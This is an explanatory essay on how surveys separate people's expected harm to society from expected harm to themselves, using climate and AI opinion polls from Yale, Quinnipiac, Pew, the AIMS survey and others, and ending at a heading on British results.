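# Believing AI Risk Is Real and Expecting to Be Harmed by It

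## What is the difference between believing a danger is real and expecting it to hurt you?

People have views on the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to society, through its effects on jobs, politics and perhaps human survival, and on the danger it poses to them personally. Psychologists and pollsters who study risk perception (how ordinary people judge dangers) have known since about 1980 that these views can differ a good deal. People tend to expect illness, radon gas in houses and climate change to harm others more than themselves, and the same pattern appears in surveys on AI.

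Imagine a retired nurse of 71 who follows the news about AI and dislikes most of it. She thinks AI will put many office workers out of a job, that criminals will use it to rob people, and that there is some chance of a catastrophe late in the century. If a pollster asked whether AI will do her much harm, she would say no. She has a pension and no job to lose, and she doubts she will live to see the catastrophe. She may be wrong about the criminals, since they often target pensioners, but she isn't contradicting herself, because she can believe all these dangers are real without expecting them to do her much harm.

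The two beliefs would be compatible even if the nurse had no pension. Suppose a hazard will ruin one person in ten in a country of 340 million, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Ruining 34 million people would be a national disaster, yet every resident can correctly say "probably not me". But the beliefs are compatible only insofar as the harm spares some people or comes after they have died. If the nurse were certain that AI would kill everyone within five years, she would have to expect to die too.

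### The steps from "it exists" to "it will hurt me soon"

A person can accept each of these claims and stop before the next:

1. The hazard exists, or is on its way.
2. It is serious.
3. It will harm other people.
4. It will harm people in my community.
5. It will harm me.
6. It will do so soon.

People usually take these steps in order, but they don't have to. Someone can expect a hazard to hurt them badly and still think it a minor matter for the country. The same person can also reach different steps for different AI dangers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He expects personal harm when it comes to jobs. He fears for his own, and can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He also mentions the killer robots of the *Terminator*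 films, but says he does not know where things will land with those. The poll's headline result, that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, fits any step from the second onwards, so the nurse and Theusch could both have given that answer.

Research on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, shows that people can know about a hazard without connecting it with themselves. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) describes a 1986 survey in a high-risk region. Every respondent knew what radon was, and most answered more than half of a set of knowledge questions correctly, but half had never thought about testing their own home. *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1992) reports that two or three years later, in roughly the same region, that share had fallen to 14%. It adds that people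 tended to think their own house was less likely to have a problem than others in the same community, so even reaching step 4 did not lead people to step 5. The 1986 result also suggests that a "no" to a question about personal harm can mean different things, since some people who give it have weighed the danger and dismissed it, while others are considering it for the first time.

A *hazard belief* is the belief that a danger exists or is already happening, whoever it may hurt. A *societal risk judgement* is a person's estimate of the harm a hazard will do to a country, to humanity or to people in general, and a *personal risk judgement* is their estimate of the harm it will do to them. The *referent* is the person or group that a survey question names as possibly harmed, such as "you", "your family" or "people in the United States". The *self-other gap* is the amount by which someone's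 societal risk judgement exceeds their personal one. The nurse has a wide gap, and Theusch may have none about jobs. The gap is negative for a person who expects to suffer more than the country does.

### Climate change as a worked example

Climate opinion is a good place to measure this difference because the same researchers have surveyed Americans about it since 2008. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from two research centres on climate communication, one at Yale University and one at George Mason University, has the most recent figures. They come from an April 2026 survey of 1,068 adults from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by random sampling, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. On whether the hazard is real, 68% said global warming is happening, 16% said it is not and 16% did not know.

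The researchers also asked respondents how much global warming will harm them and other people. The share who answered "a great deal" or "a moderate amount" was 68% for future generations, 58% for people in the United States, 51% for people in their community, 49% for their family and 45% for themselves. The previous wave of the Yale and George Mason centres' *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from November 2025, produced nearly the same figures. A month after that, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens a stricter question, whether climate change would do a "large amount" of harm within the next 50 years.

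| Referent | Yale and George Mason, April 2026: at least moderate harm | Yale and George Mason, November 2025: at least moderate harm | YouGov, December 2025: large amount of harm within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and animal species | 68% | 69% | |
| Future generations | 68% | 68% | |
| The world | | | 41% |
| The world's poor | 64% | 64% | |
| People in developing countries | 62% | 62% | |
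| The United States, or people in it | 58% | 60% | 34% |
| The health of Americans | 58% | 59% | |
| The respondent's community | 51% | 48% | 21% |
| The respondent's family | 49% | 48% | |
| The respondent | 45% | 44% | 16% |

The figures in each column fall from distant referents to the respondent. The differences between adjacent referents are often too small to trust (two points between community and family in April, none in November), but all three surveys show the same overall decline.

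The drop is larger between the country and the community than between the community and "me". The first step accounts for 7 of the 13 points between "people in the United States" and "me" in April, 12 of 16 in November, and 13 of 18 in the YouGov poll. So a good part of what looks like people exempting themselves comes from their exempting the place where they live.

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions*, Bergquist, Sandlund and Bjälkebring (2026) pooled 83 comparisons covering 70,337 people in 17 countries. In 81 of the 83, people on average rated their own climate risk below that of others, by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). The difference was smaller when "others" meant someone specific, such as neighbours, and larger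 when it meant compatriots or humanity.

### What the staircase leaves open

The published percentages don't show how many people, like the nurse, expect global warming to harm the country but not themselves. If everyone who expects personal harm also expects national harm, then the 58% who expected national harm and the 45% who expected personal harm in April leave exactly 13% of Americans in the nurse's position. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, the figure is 55%. The true figure is presumably much closer to 13%, since few people can think that global warming will hurt them and spare the country, but finding it requires comparing each respondent's two answers. The same comparison is needed to tell whether the 68% who think global warming is happening are the same people as the 68% who expect it to harm future generations, though most of them probably are.

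In studies that compare self and others directly, 65% of participants rated their own risk lower than other people's, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*, which summarises the meta-analysis. That is higher than the 55% ceiling calculated above, probably because the staircase counts only people whose answers for the country and for themselves fall on opposite sides of the yes/no cutoff. Someone who expects "a great deal" of harm for the country and "a moderate amount" for herself has a self-other gap, but she counts as a yes on both questions and adds nothing to the 13 points. Those points are the difference between two head counts, so they do not measure how wide the average person's gap is.

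The answers also estimate different things. "People in the United States" covers some 340 million people in very different places, so a flood that ruins one state can justify answering "a great deal" for the whole group, while "you" refers to one person at one address. Even perfect forecasters could therefore expect less harm to themselves than to the country, and the gap alone is not evidence that anyone is mistaken. Magnus Bergquist, the meta-analysis's first author, makes a similar point in the Gothenburg summary, where he says that the studies cannot establish whether any individual is too optimistic because they do not measure people's actual risk.

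Surveys need to ask about timing, the last of the six steps, separately. In April 2026, 47% of Americans thought global warming was harming people in the United States "right now", 11 points fewer than thought it would do so at some point. 46% said they had personally experienced its effects, about as many as expected it to harm them. These are different beliefs, because someone can experience an effect, such as an odd winter, without being harmed by it.

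### How much harm counts

Nearly half of Americans expect climate change to hurt them on the Yale and George Mason wording, compared with about one in six on YouGov's. The main difference is presumably the threshold, which is "moderate" harm in the first and "large" harm in the second. YouGov also set a 50-year limit, interviewed only citizens, and drew them from a panel that people choose to join. The time limit must matter to someone aged 75. Among adults under 30, 22% expected a large amount of personal harm, compared with 14% of older adults.

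With a stricter threshold, fewer people count as expecting harm, and the relative difference between expecting it for the country and for oneself grows. On the looser wording, 1.3 times as many people expected harm to the country as to themselves, and on the stricter wording, 2.1 times as many did. A gap of "13 points" or "18 points" is therefore almost meaningless without the answer options.

In the YouGov poll, 47% thought they would see catastrophic impacts of climate change within their lifetime, but only 16% expected a large amount of harm to themselves in the next 50 years. At least 31% of the sample therefore expected to see catastrophic impacts without expecting great harm to themselves. A quarter thought climate change was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. That is also more than the 16% who expected large personal harm, although extinction could be centuries away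 and the question about personal harm covered only 50 years.

### Worry is something else

People who worry about a danger don't always expect it to hurt them much. In April 2026, 66% of Americans were at least "somewhat worried" about global warming, and 45% expected it to do them at least moderate harm. So at least 21% of Americans worried about it without expecting that much harm to themselves. They may be worried about their grandchildren, people in Bangladesh, or nobody in particular.

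Worry is a feeling, whereas hazard beliefs and risk judgements are claims about the world that can turn out true or false. Weinstein and colleagues list "fear and worry" and "beliefs about personal susceptibility" as separate influences on people's decisions to take precautions. Survey figures for worry also depend on how much worry is counted. In the April survey, 77% were at least "a little worried" that extreme heat might harm their local area, while 51% expected global warming to do their community moderate harm or worse. Answers about whether global warming is important "to you personally" are also easy to misread. About 65% said it was at least somewhat important, but a person can consider a war on another continent important without expecting to be harmed by it.

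### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers were asking people separately about themselves and others before climate polling began. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On the whole, they rated their chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. Not everyone in a class can be below average, so the group as a whole seemed to be wrong, even though any single student might have been right. Weinstein later made similar comparisons for health risks and radon.

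Crime researchers arrived at the same distinction by studying a different question. Most people know about serious crime from newspapers, television and friends' stories, and in the early 1980s researchers wanted to know which beliefs this second-hand information changes. This work led to the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that mass media change people's beliefs about risk to society more than their beliefs about risk to themselves. Three early studies supported it. A single question about "the risk of crime" could not have tested the hypothesis, so researchers used a separate survey question for each judgement.

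Climate surveys expanded the pair into the long list of referents in the table above, and AI researchers then adapted questions from research on environmental threats. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) used three such items to ask 1,232 US adults in late 2021 whether robots and AIs may be harmful "to me personally", "to people in the USA" and "to future generations of people". Respondents agreed less strongly with the item about themselves than with the other two. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported the same order for the 2023 round. For much of their analysis, though, Pauketat and colleagues averaged the three answers into one index of "perceived threat", on which the retired nurse could score the same as someone who expects moderate harm to everybody, including herself.

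## How do surveys separate harm to society from harm to oneself?

A survey can separate harm to society from harm to oneself by asking people the same question twice and changing only who is harmed. Climate researchers do this, but many of the AI figures that reach the news come from questions that differ in several ways at once. For example, a pollster might ask all adults how concerned they are about AI and ask workers whether they fear for their own jobs. If a reader subtracts one percentage from the other, the result reflects the other differences between the questions as well as who is harmed. Interpreting it therefore requires knowing what each type of question measures.

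### Agreeing that AI "may be harmful"

The nonprofit Sentience Institute's AIMS survey uses three statements that differ only in who might be harmed. Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents how much they agreed that AIs may be harmful to "me personally", to people in the USA and to future generations. Respondents could choose one of six levels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "no opinion".

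The answers measure how readily someone accepts that harm is possible. A person who strongly agrees that AI "may" harm them could put the chance at 2% or 90%, and could be thinking of a stolen password or their own death. The word "may" also makes the statement about the country easier to accept, because it is true if AI harms anyone there. Someone who thinks every American runs the same small risk could reasonably agree strongly with the statement about "people in the USA" and only somewhat with the one about "me". Respondents in 2021 did agree less about themselves, and the wording could explain some of the difference.

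Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which is called acquiescence. Pauketat and colleagues list it as a possible distortion in their results. Anyone who agrees equally with all three statements shows no self-other gap, so acquiescence would make the average gap look smaller than it is.

In a summary of the 2021 and 2023 rounds, the Sentience Institute described the trend as a rise in "expectations of AI harm". That is stronger than what respondents agreed to, since a person can accept that AI may be harmful without expecting it to cause harm.

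### What an average of the three answers hides

For their "perceived threat" index, Pauketat and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, counted "no opinion" as 4, and averaged them. If the retired nurse gives 2 for herself, 6 for people in the USA and 7 for future generations, her average is 5. A man who gives 5 each time has the same average, although he sees no difference between the threats and she rates the threat to the country four points above the threat to herself.

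Changes in the index are ambiguous in the same way. Pauketat and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,169 adults in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Perceived threat had risen, one of only nine statistically significant changes among 93 comparisons, and they concluded that US adults had become "more threatened by AIs". But a hypothetical 0.3-point rise in the index could come from a 0.9-point rise in the answers about "me" alone, which would shrink the self-other gap, or from a 0.45-point rise in only the two societal answers, which would widen it.

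Averaging the answers to the three statements reduces the noise in any single answer, which helps show who feels threatened by AI in general. But two of the statements are about other people, so the index mostly measures perceived risk to society, with some personal risk mixed in. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) used the same index in a further survey of 1,099 adults that summer. It described great concern about "personal, national, and existential threats from AI", combining judgements that the three statements measure separately.

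### How concerned are you?

Survey questions about concern over AI often don't specify who might be harmed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,397 US adults in March, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned when asked "How concerned are you about AI". That group would include people who worry about society but not themselves, as well as people who worry only about their own jobs.

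Specifying who would be harmed helps, but concern still mixes how likely a harm seems, how bad it would be, and how anxious a person is. Someone can be very concerned about human extinction while putting its chance at 1%, and someone who is certain to lose a job he hates may not be concerned at all. In the same poll, 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, reports that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

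The 73% and 30% figures come from questions about different dangers, and only people with jobs answered the one about jobs, so the difference between them doesn't measure a self-other gap. People with jobs made up 63% of the March sample, so the 30% amounts to about 19% of all adults.

### More harm than good in "your day-to-day life"

Surveys also commonly ask for a net judgement. The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will bring more good or more harm to "your day-to-day life". It first put the question to 1,562 adults in April 2025, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and has repeated it twice since.

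| | More harm | More good | No opinion | More harm, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 54% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 61% |

Journalists have read these figures in three ways. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, a Bloomberg story that the Los Angeles Times carried, reported the March result correctly in the text, but the headline presented it as a forecast of harm. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) had almost the same headline. A year earlier, The Letter Two's *Americans Worry AI Will Cut Jobs* (2025) presented the 44% as an answer to whether AI is helping or hurting society. Ticong (2026), in *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, mentioned daily life in the article, but the headline doesn't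 specify who or what would be harmed.

The Los Angeles Times headline is right that respondents were asked about themselves, since the question says "your", but it misstates what they were estimating. They were asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, not whether it was likely to harm them. Someone who expects AI to help her every day but also to cause one wrongly refused insurance claim will answer "more good", although she expects to be harmed. If she expected no benefit and a few more spam calls, she would answer "more harm" without expecting anything serious. So the 55% could be higher or lower than the share of Americans who think AI is likely to harm them. The phrase "day-to-day" may also lead people to think about emails and customer service rather than a catastrophe that they consider unlikely but would certainly count as harm.

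The Letter Two's reading is a bigger problem for measuring the gap between what people expect for themselves and what they expect for society, because it treats an answer about oneself as an answer about society. A reader who trusted both articles could use the same question as evidence of both expectations.

Some evidence suggests that respondents took "your" literally. In March 2026, 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 41% of those in households earning over $200,000. For education, 62% of both groups expected more harm than good. This pattern would fit people answering the first question about their own circumstances and the second about the country. But the evidence is weak, because the income gap was just as wide on health care, where the question didn't say "your".

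### "No difference" and "don't know"

The day-to-day question has no option for people who think AI will make little difference to them, or will do equal amounts of good and harm. They have to pick a side or decline to answer. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites an Office for National Statistics survey of British adults in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal. Counting only those who picked a side would give two pessimists for every optimist and leave out the largest group.

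Quinnipiac offered a middle option on jobs in March 2026, and 18% of adults said AI would not make much difference to the number of job opportunities. People are probably more likely to choose a middle option on a personal question than on a societal one, since it is easier to imagine AI having little effect on one person than on a whole country. A survey that offered it only on the personal question would therefore tend to exaggerate the gap between expected harm to society and expected harm to oneself.

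People also say "don't know" far more often when the interviewer offers it as an answer. In the March poll, 11% gave no opinion on harm in their day-to-day lives without being offered that option. A few minutes later, the same people were asked whether those leading AI development represent their interests, and 46% chose the option of not knowing enough to say. The subjects differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the 55% and the 34% have no firm view.

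Excluding people without an opinion can reverse a ranking. In March 2026, the oldest respondents, born between 1928 and 1945, looked the least pessimistic about their daily lives, with 48% expecting more harm, but 30% of them had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 69% expected more harm, the highest share of any generation, compared with 60% of the youngest adults. The oldest group is presumably small, so its exact percentages are not very reliable. Across all adults, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, or by 8 points if those without an opinion are excluded.

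In the AIMS reports, Pauketat and colleagues excluded "no opinion" answers from the percentages and scored them at the midpoint of the index. In 2021, an average of about 11% of people answered "no opinion" to each harm statement. If 60% of those who gave an opinion agree with such a statement, only about 54% of the whole sample agrees.

### Chances out of 100

The 55% in the March poll is a share of people, not a probability, so it doesn't measure how likely any of those people think harm is. To measure that, a researcher has to ask each respondent for a number, such as the chance from 0 to 100 that they will lose their job to AI within ten years, and the chance that an average worker will.

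Asking for probabilities can show whether people think their own risk differs from the average. A woman might be nearly certain that AI will put millions of people out of work, yet give a 10% chance of losing her own job and 10% for the average worker. She would look inconsistent in a survey of concern or agreement, but these two numbers show that she thinks her risk is average. However, many people don't think in probabilities. Some write 50 when they mean that they have no idea, and few can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, which matters for disasters.

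Pollsters often describe risk in words instead of numbers. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico in September and asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze added these together and wrote that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity. But one person may use "moderate" to mean 5% and another to mean 40%, and someone could reasonably call a 5% risk of human extinction "significant". The meaning of these words also depends on the harm. A "moderate" risk of losing one's job probably means a much higher probability than a "moderate" risk of extinction.

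The AIMS survey shows how much a question's format can affect the views people appear to hold, although the example concerns what AI will become, not what harm it will do. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues asked Americans whether AIs could ever be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, and the answers split between yes, no and not sure. When asked how likely this was within 100 years, most seemed to think it likely. When asked to guess the number of years, most guesses were 20 or below, though this leaves out everyone who thought it would never happen.

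### Comparing oneself with the average person

Direct comparison asks respondents to rate their own risk against the average person's in a single question. An AI version would ask whether your chance of being harmed by AI is higher than, lower than or about the same as the average person's. Weinstein used direct comparison with his students in 1980. A similar method asks for the two estimates separately and then compares them. In *Optimism bias and values instilled at home influence Poles’ insurance decisions*, from the Polish insurance industry's association, PIU, respondents put their own chance of causing a road accident at 12% and other people's at 19%.

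When both sides of the comparison are individuals, the size of the country no longer makes harm to others seem likelier. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes how psychologists at SWPS University in Poland applied a similar idea to AI. They asked about the risk to "you and your close ones", someone in your city, a citizen and a person in the world, and perceived risk rose with distance. The closest category was a small group and the others were single people, so if anything, group size should have made the risk seem higher for the closest category.

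A single question that asks people to compare their own risk with the average person's doesn't show how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who puts the average person's risk at 90% and her own at 80% will answer "less likely", while someone who puts both at 2% will answer "about as likely" and so seem more worried about himself than she is. The answer also depends on whom respondents picture as average, and comparative ratings are prone to statistical artefacts that can make a group look biased when it isn't. Asking for the two estimates separately is better, because researchers can see how high each one is and still compare them.

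### Which AI, what harm, and by when?

Most of the questions above leave "harm" undefined, so a respondent can think of unemployment when asked about herself and of autonomous weapons when asked about humanity. The difference between her answers then isn't a self-other gap, because she has judged two different dangers.

The surveys' definitions of AI don't help much either. Quinnipiac's interviewers described it as technology that lets computers do things people usually do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. The AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" included virtual copies of human brains, and machines that "may exist now or in the future". The second definition would probably bring stranger dangers to mind. Dreksler and colleagues mention a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which saying "AI", "robots" or both made little difference to the answers. But that question was about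 which applications use the technology, and the respondents had never seen ChatGPT.

People also disagree about where the harm would come from. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose the agents. A general question about harm would count both groups together, though someone in the first may be thinking of scams and someone in the second of extinction.

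Time causes a similar problem, because neither the three AIMS statements nor the day-to-day question has a deadline. "Future generations" changes the date as well as the people, so a 71-year-old can agree that AI may harm them but disagree that it may harm her, only because she expects the harm to come after 2060. This may matter less for AI than for climate change. According to the Sentience Institute's summary, the median guess in 2023 was that human-level AI was five years away, so many respondents presumably expected to be alive for its effects. Only putting the same deadline in both questions would rule out a difference caused by timing.

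### What came before the question

The order of questions can change the answers too. In April 2025, Quinnipiac's interviewers asked people how often they used tools such as ChatGPT and what they used them for, just before asking about harm in day-to-day life. In March 2026, the harm question instead followed questions about how excited and how concerned people were, whether AI was moving faster than expected, whether they trusted it and how much it already affected them. People who have just listed what they use AI for may be more likely to think of the good it will do. The change in order could therefore explain some of the rise from 44% to 55%, but probably not most of it, because other answers also became more negative over the same period. For example, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

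The AIMS researchers took more care, randomizing the order of the three harm statements so that none always came first. When ordering questions in the 2023 supplement, they also considered how earlier ones might affect answers to later ones. The same three statements appeared that year in two surveys, one mostly about the moral standing of sentient AI and the other about its risks, so a difference between the two sets of answers could be due to the surrounding questions.

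### How many people expect harm only to others?

As with the climate figures, two percentages can't show how many people, like the nurse, expect AI to harm society but not themselves, however well the questions are worded. Suppose 60% of people expect AI to harm society and 35% expect it to harm them. The share who expect both could be anything from zero to 35%, so the share who expect only societal harm could be anything from 25% to 60%.

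| Out of 100 people | Greatest overlap | Unrelated answers | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect harm to society and themselves | 35 | 21 | 0 |
| Expect harm to society only | 25 | 39 | 60 |
| Expect harm to themselves only | 0 | 14 | 35 |
| Expect neither | 40 | 26 | 5 |

The share who expect only societal harm can therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. All three columns produce the same headline figures and the same 25-point difference. The last column is hard to believe, because in it more than a third of the population expects AI to harm them but not society. The middle column shows the result if the two answers are unrelated. People who expect AI to harm society are presumably more likely than others to expect it to harm them. Under that assumption, the true figure is between 25% and 39%, which is still a wide range.

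Each AIMS respondent rated all three referents, and Pauketat and colleagues have published the data, so anyone can count, rather than assume, how many people agreed about harm to the country but disagreed about harm to themselves. A table of these answers needs a separate row for people with no opinion, because they are not the same people for every statement.

When a survey pairs the two questions, a respondent who sees "me personally" next to "people in the USA" may notice the contrast and feel that she ought to give different answers, or the same one. A pollster can avoid this by asking half the sample about themselves and the other half about the country, but then nobody has answered both questions, so the pollster can't tell how many people expect harm only to others. Asking everyone both questions in random order is a fair compromise. Researchers can check the averages using each person's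 first answer, given before any contrast was visible, and use both answers to count the people who expect harm only to others.

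## How large is the gap for AI, and does it ever reverse?

When researchers ask the same people how AI will affect them and how it will affect others, more of them usually expect harm to others than to themselves. The gap varies a lot. In Poland it is one to four points on a 100-point scale, while in one American study 43% of people were more concerned about society than about themselves. In some polls the gap nearly disappears when people who expect little or no effect are excluded. It reverses in one small group of Britons, who expect AI to be worse for them than for society.

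### Counting the people with a gap

Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and online tools about reasoning, compared each person's concern about AI's effects on their own life with their concern about its effects on society, which most polls don't do. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes the October 2025 survey of 403 US adults. For their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern and 36% one of the two lowest. For society, 55% chose one of the two highest and 21% one of the two lowest.

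Of the individuals surveyed, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, 54% were equally concerned about both, and 2.4%, or about ten people, were more concerned about themselves. Anyone highly concerned about their own life but not about society must be in that 2.4%, so the share highly concerned about society alone must be between 20% and about 22%. For the remaining people with a gap, a little over a fifth of the sample, both concerns were on the same side of the threshold for high concern.

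Most individual gaps were small. The average gap was 0.52 of a step on the answer scale across the whole sample, or about 1.3 steps among people who were more concerned about society. At least two-thirds of those people must therefore have had a gap of only one step.

It is unclear whether the scale's maximum was 4 or 5. Travis M. describes five answers scored from 0 to 4 for the study's questions about 16 specific AI dangers, but says that the scale for these two general questions ran from 0 to 5. The average gap is 13% of the maximum if the scale ended at 4, and about 10% if it ended at 5. The head counts are the same either way.

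The sample is a bigger limitation. Clearer Thinking recruited the 403 participants through Positly, its own online platform for study recruitment. They are presumably more comfortable with technology than most Americans, and only one reported having no knowledge of AI. But participants answered these two questions before reading about any specific danger, so the later descriptions, which were long for half the sample, can't have created the gap.

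### A few points out of a hundred

The Polish study measured something closer to a forecast. Paweł Muniak's report for SWPS University used a survey of 1,029 adults, conducted online in September and October 2025. The sample was representative by sex, age, education and place of residence. Respondents rated the chance that AI would negatively affect someone's working or private life "in the coming months or years", from 0 ("completely impossible") to 100 ("quite certain").

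| Whose life | Average difference from "you or those closest to you" | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| An average person in the respondent's city | +1.20 points | 0.11 |
| An average citizen of the country | +2.44 points | 0.23 |
| An average person in the world | +3.72 points | 0.35 |

With these averages, a woman who rated the risk to herself and her family at 50 would rate it at about 51 for someone in her city, 52 for the average Pole and 54 for the average person in the world. These increases are almost equal, whereas in the American climate surveys most of the increase came between the respondent's community and the country.

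All three differences are statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce them in a sample of this size, but they could still be small. Cohen's d measures the size of a difference by dividing it by a standard deviation, so that researchers can compare results from different scales. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so 0.35 falls between the two.

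Dividing each difference in the table by its d gives a standard deviation of only about 10.6 points, which is surprisingly narrow for guesses on a 100-point scale, where 25 would be more usual. The likely explanation is that Muniak's statistical model separates how worried a person is in general from how that person's four answers differ, and the 10.6 points are probably only the variation left after general worry is removed. If the full spread were 25 points, the largest gap would have a d of about 0.15, so I would not compare the Polish effect sizes with the half a standard deviation that Bergquist and colleagues found for climate change. The differences in points are easier to interpret.

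### Why the American gap looks so much larger

Converted to a 100-point scale, the average gap in the Clearer Thinking study is 10 to 13 points, several times the Polish gap for an average citizen. But respondents answered different questions in the studies, so the larger gap doesn't show that Americans exempt themselves more than Poles do.

Part of the contrast arises because one result is reported as a head count and the other as an average. Suppose half of Poles rated the average citizen's risk five points above their own, and the other half rated the two risks equally. The average gap would be 2.5 points, almost exactly what SWPS found, and a headline stating that half the country thinks AI is more dangerous for others would also be accurate.

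The questions also differ in who counts as "others". "Society" covers everyone, along with elections, schools and the news, whereas the Polish respondents judged one average person at a time. The phrase "you or those closest to you" also adds other people to the respondent's own side of the comparison. If AI had an independent 20% chance of harming each person, the chance that it would harm at least one member of a family of five would be 67%. A respondent who took the wording literally should have given a much higher number for the family than for the average citizen. Few people can have done that calculation, but some must have thought of a relative at risk, such as a daughter who works as a translator, and this would narrow the gap.

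The American study also measured concern, which can be greater for society simply because more people would suffer, so its figures are better evidence of where people direct their worry. The Polish study asked participants for probabilities over a short period, which makes it better evidence of whether people think they are safer than the average person. They seem to think they are slightly safer.

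### Less harm, or less of everything?

People may expect less harm to themselves than to others because they think AI will be better for them, or because they expect it to affect them less, whether for better or worse. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 helps separate these explanations because respondents could answer that AI makes no difference.

| Effect of AI on | Hurts | Helps | No difference |
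|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| US job creation | 56% | 21% | 21% |
| The national economy | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| US competitiveness with other countries | 32% | 38% | 29% |
| The respondent's own personal life | 30% | 26% | 43% |

Most of the rows in the "hurts" column differ in subject as well as in the people they cover, so the column can't be read as a step-by-step decline from the nation to the individual, the way the climate change figures can. Only "people's daily lives" and "own personal life" come close to being the same question about different people.

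Between those two rows, the share who said AI hurts falls by 8 points, the share who said it helps falls by 7, and "no difference" rises by 15. The first drop alone would look like an ordinary self-other gap, but among voters who expected any effect, 54% said AI hurts people's daily lives and 54% said it hurts their own. On balance, voters thought AI affected them less than it affected other people, but no more favorably. The retired nurse would probably be among the 43% who saw no difference.

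### Does Pew's 2025 report show a reversal?

The best-known figures on personal harm appear to contradict the findings above. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults. 43% thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them, 24% expected the opposite and 33% were unsure (*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). In the same survey, 35% expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative and 17% expected it to be positive (*Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*). The share expecting harm to themselves was therefore 8 points higher than the share expecting harm to the country.

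This is not good evidence of a reversal because the two questions differed, as the full wording published with the results shows (Pew Research Center, 2025). Respondents could say that the impact on the country would be "equally positive and negative", and 33% did. When asked about themselves, they could choose only harm, benefit or "not sure". The question about the country also set a period of 20 years, while the personal one had no time limit.

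The two questions are a little more comparable if we leave out everyone who didn't take a side. Of those who did, 67% were negative about the country and 64% about themselves. The apparent reversal disappears and the gap shrinks to three points, but I don't think we can tell from this which way the true difference ran. The lack of a middle option may have pushed people with mixed views towards "harm" in particular.

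Pew Research Center later asked a matched pair of questions, which differed only in whether the impact was on "society" or "you, personally". The rest of the wording, including "over the next 20 years", and the answer options were identical (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. 40% expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative impact on themselves and 23% a positive one.

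The gap is therefore 9 points on the negative side, and there is also a gap on the positive side. Unlike the voters in the Fox News poll, these respondents expected AI to be better, or at least less bad, for them than for others. Of those who took a side, 71% were negative about society and 57% about themselves. One weakness is that the society question came first.

The new figures also suggest roughly how the missing option affected the 2024 results. If opinion had stayed the same between the two surveys, the 27% who chose "equally positive and negative" for themselves in 2026 would have had to pick another answer in 2024, with about 12 points choosing harm, 1 benefit and 14 "not sure". Opinion surely shifted somewhat in 18 months, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a missing option could reverse a gap.

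Of the 1,013 AI experts surveyed for the 2025 report, 15% expected AI to harm them and 15% expected it to be bad for the country, while 76% expected to benefit and 56% expected the country to benefit. The personal question again had no middle option, so some of the 20-point difference in expected benefit may come from people with mixed views. Experts might also have good reason to expect more benefit than the rest of the country, since many earn their living from AI.

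Comparing questions that don't match can exaggerate the gap as easily as reverse it. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* found that 57% of US adults rate the risks of AI for society as high. That question was only about risks, whereas the 31% who expect a negative impact on themselves were answering a question about AI's overall impact. Subtracting one figure from the other would give a gap of 26 points, nearly three times the gap in the matched questions.

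### Britain, where the gap nearly vanishes and then reverses

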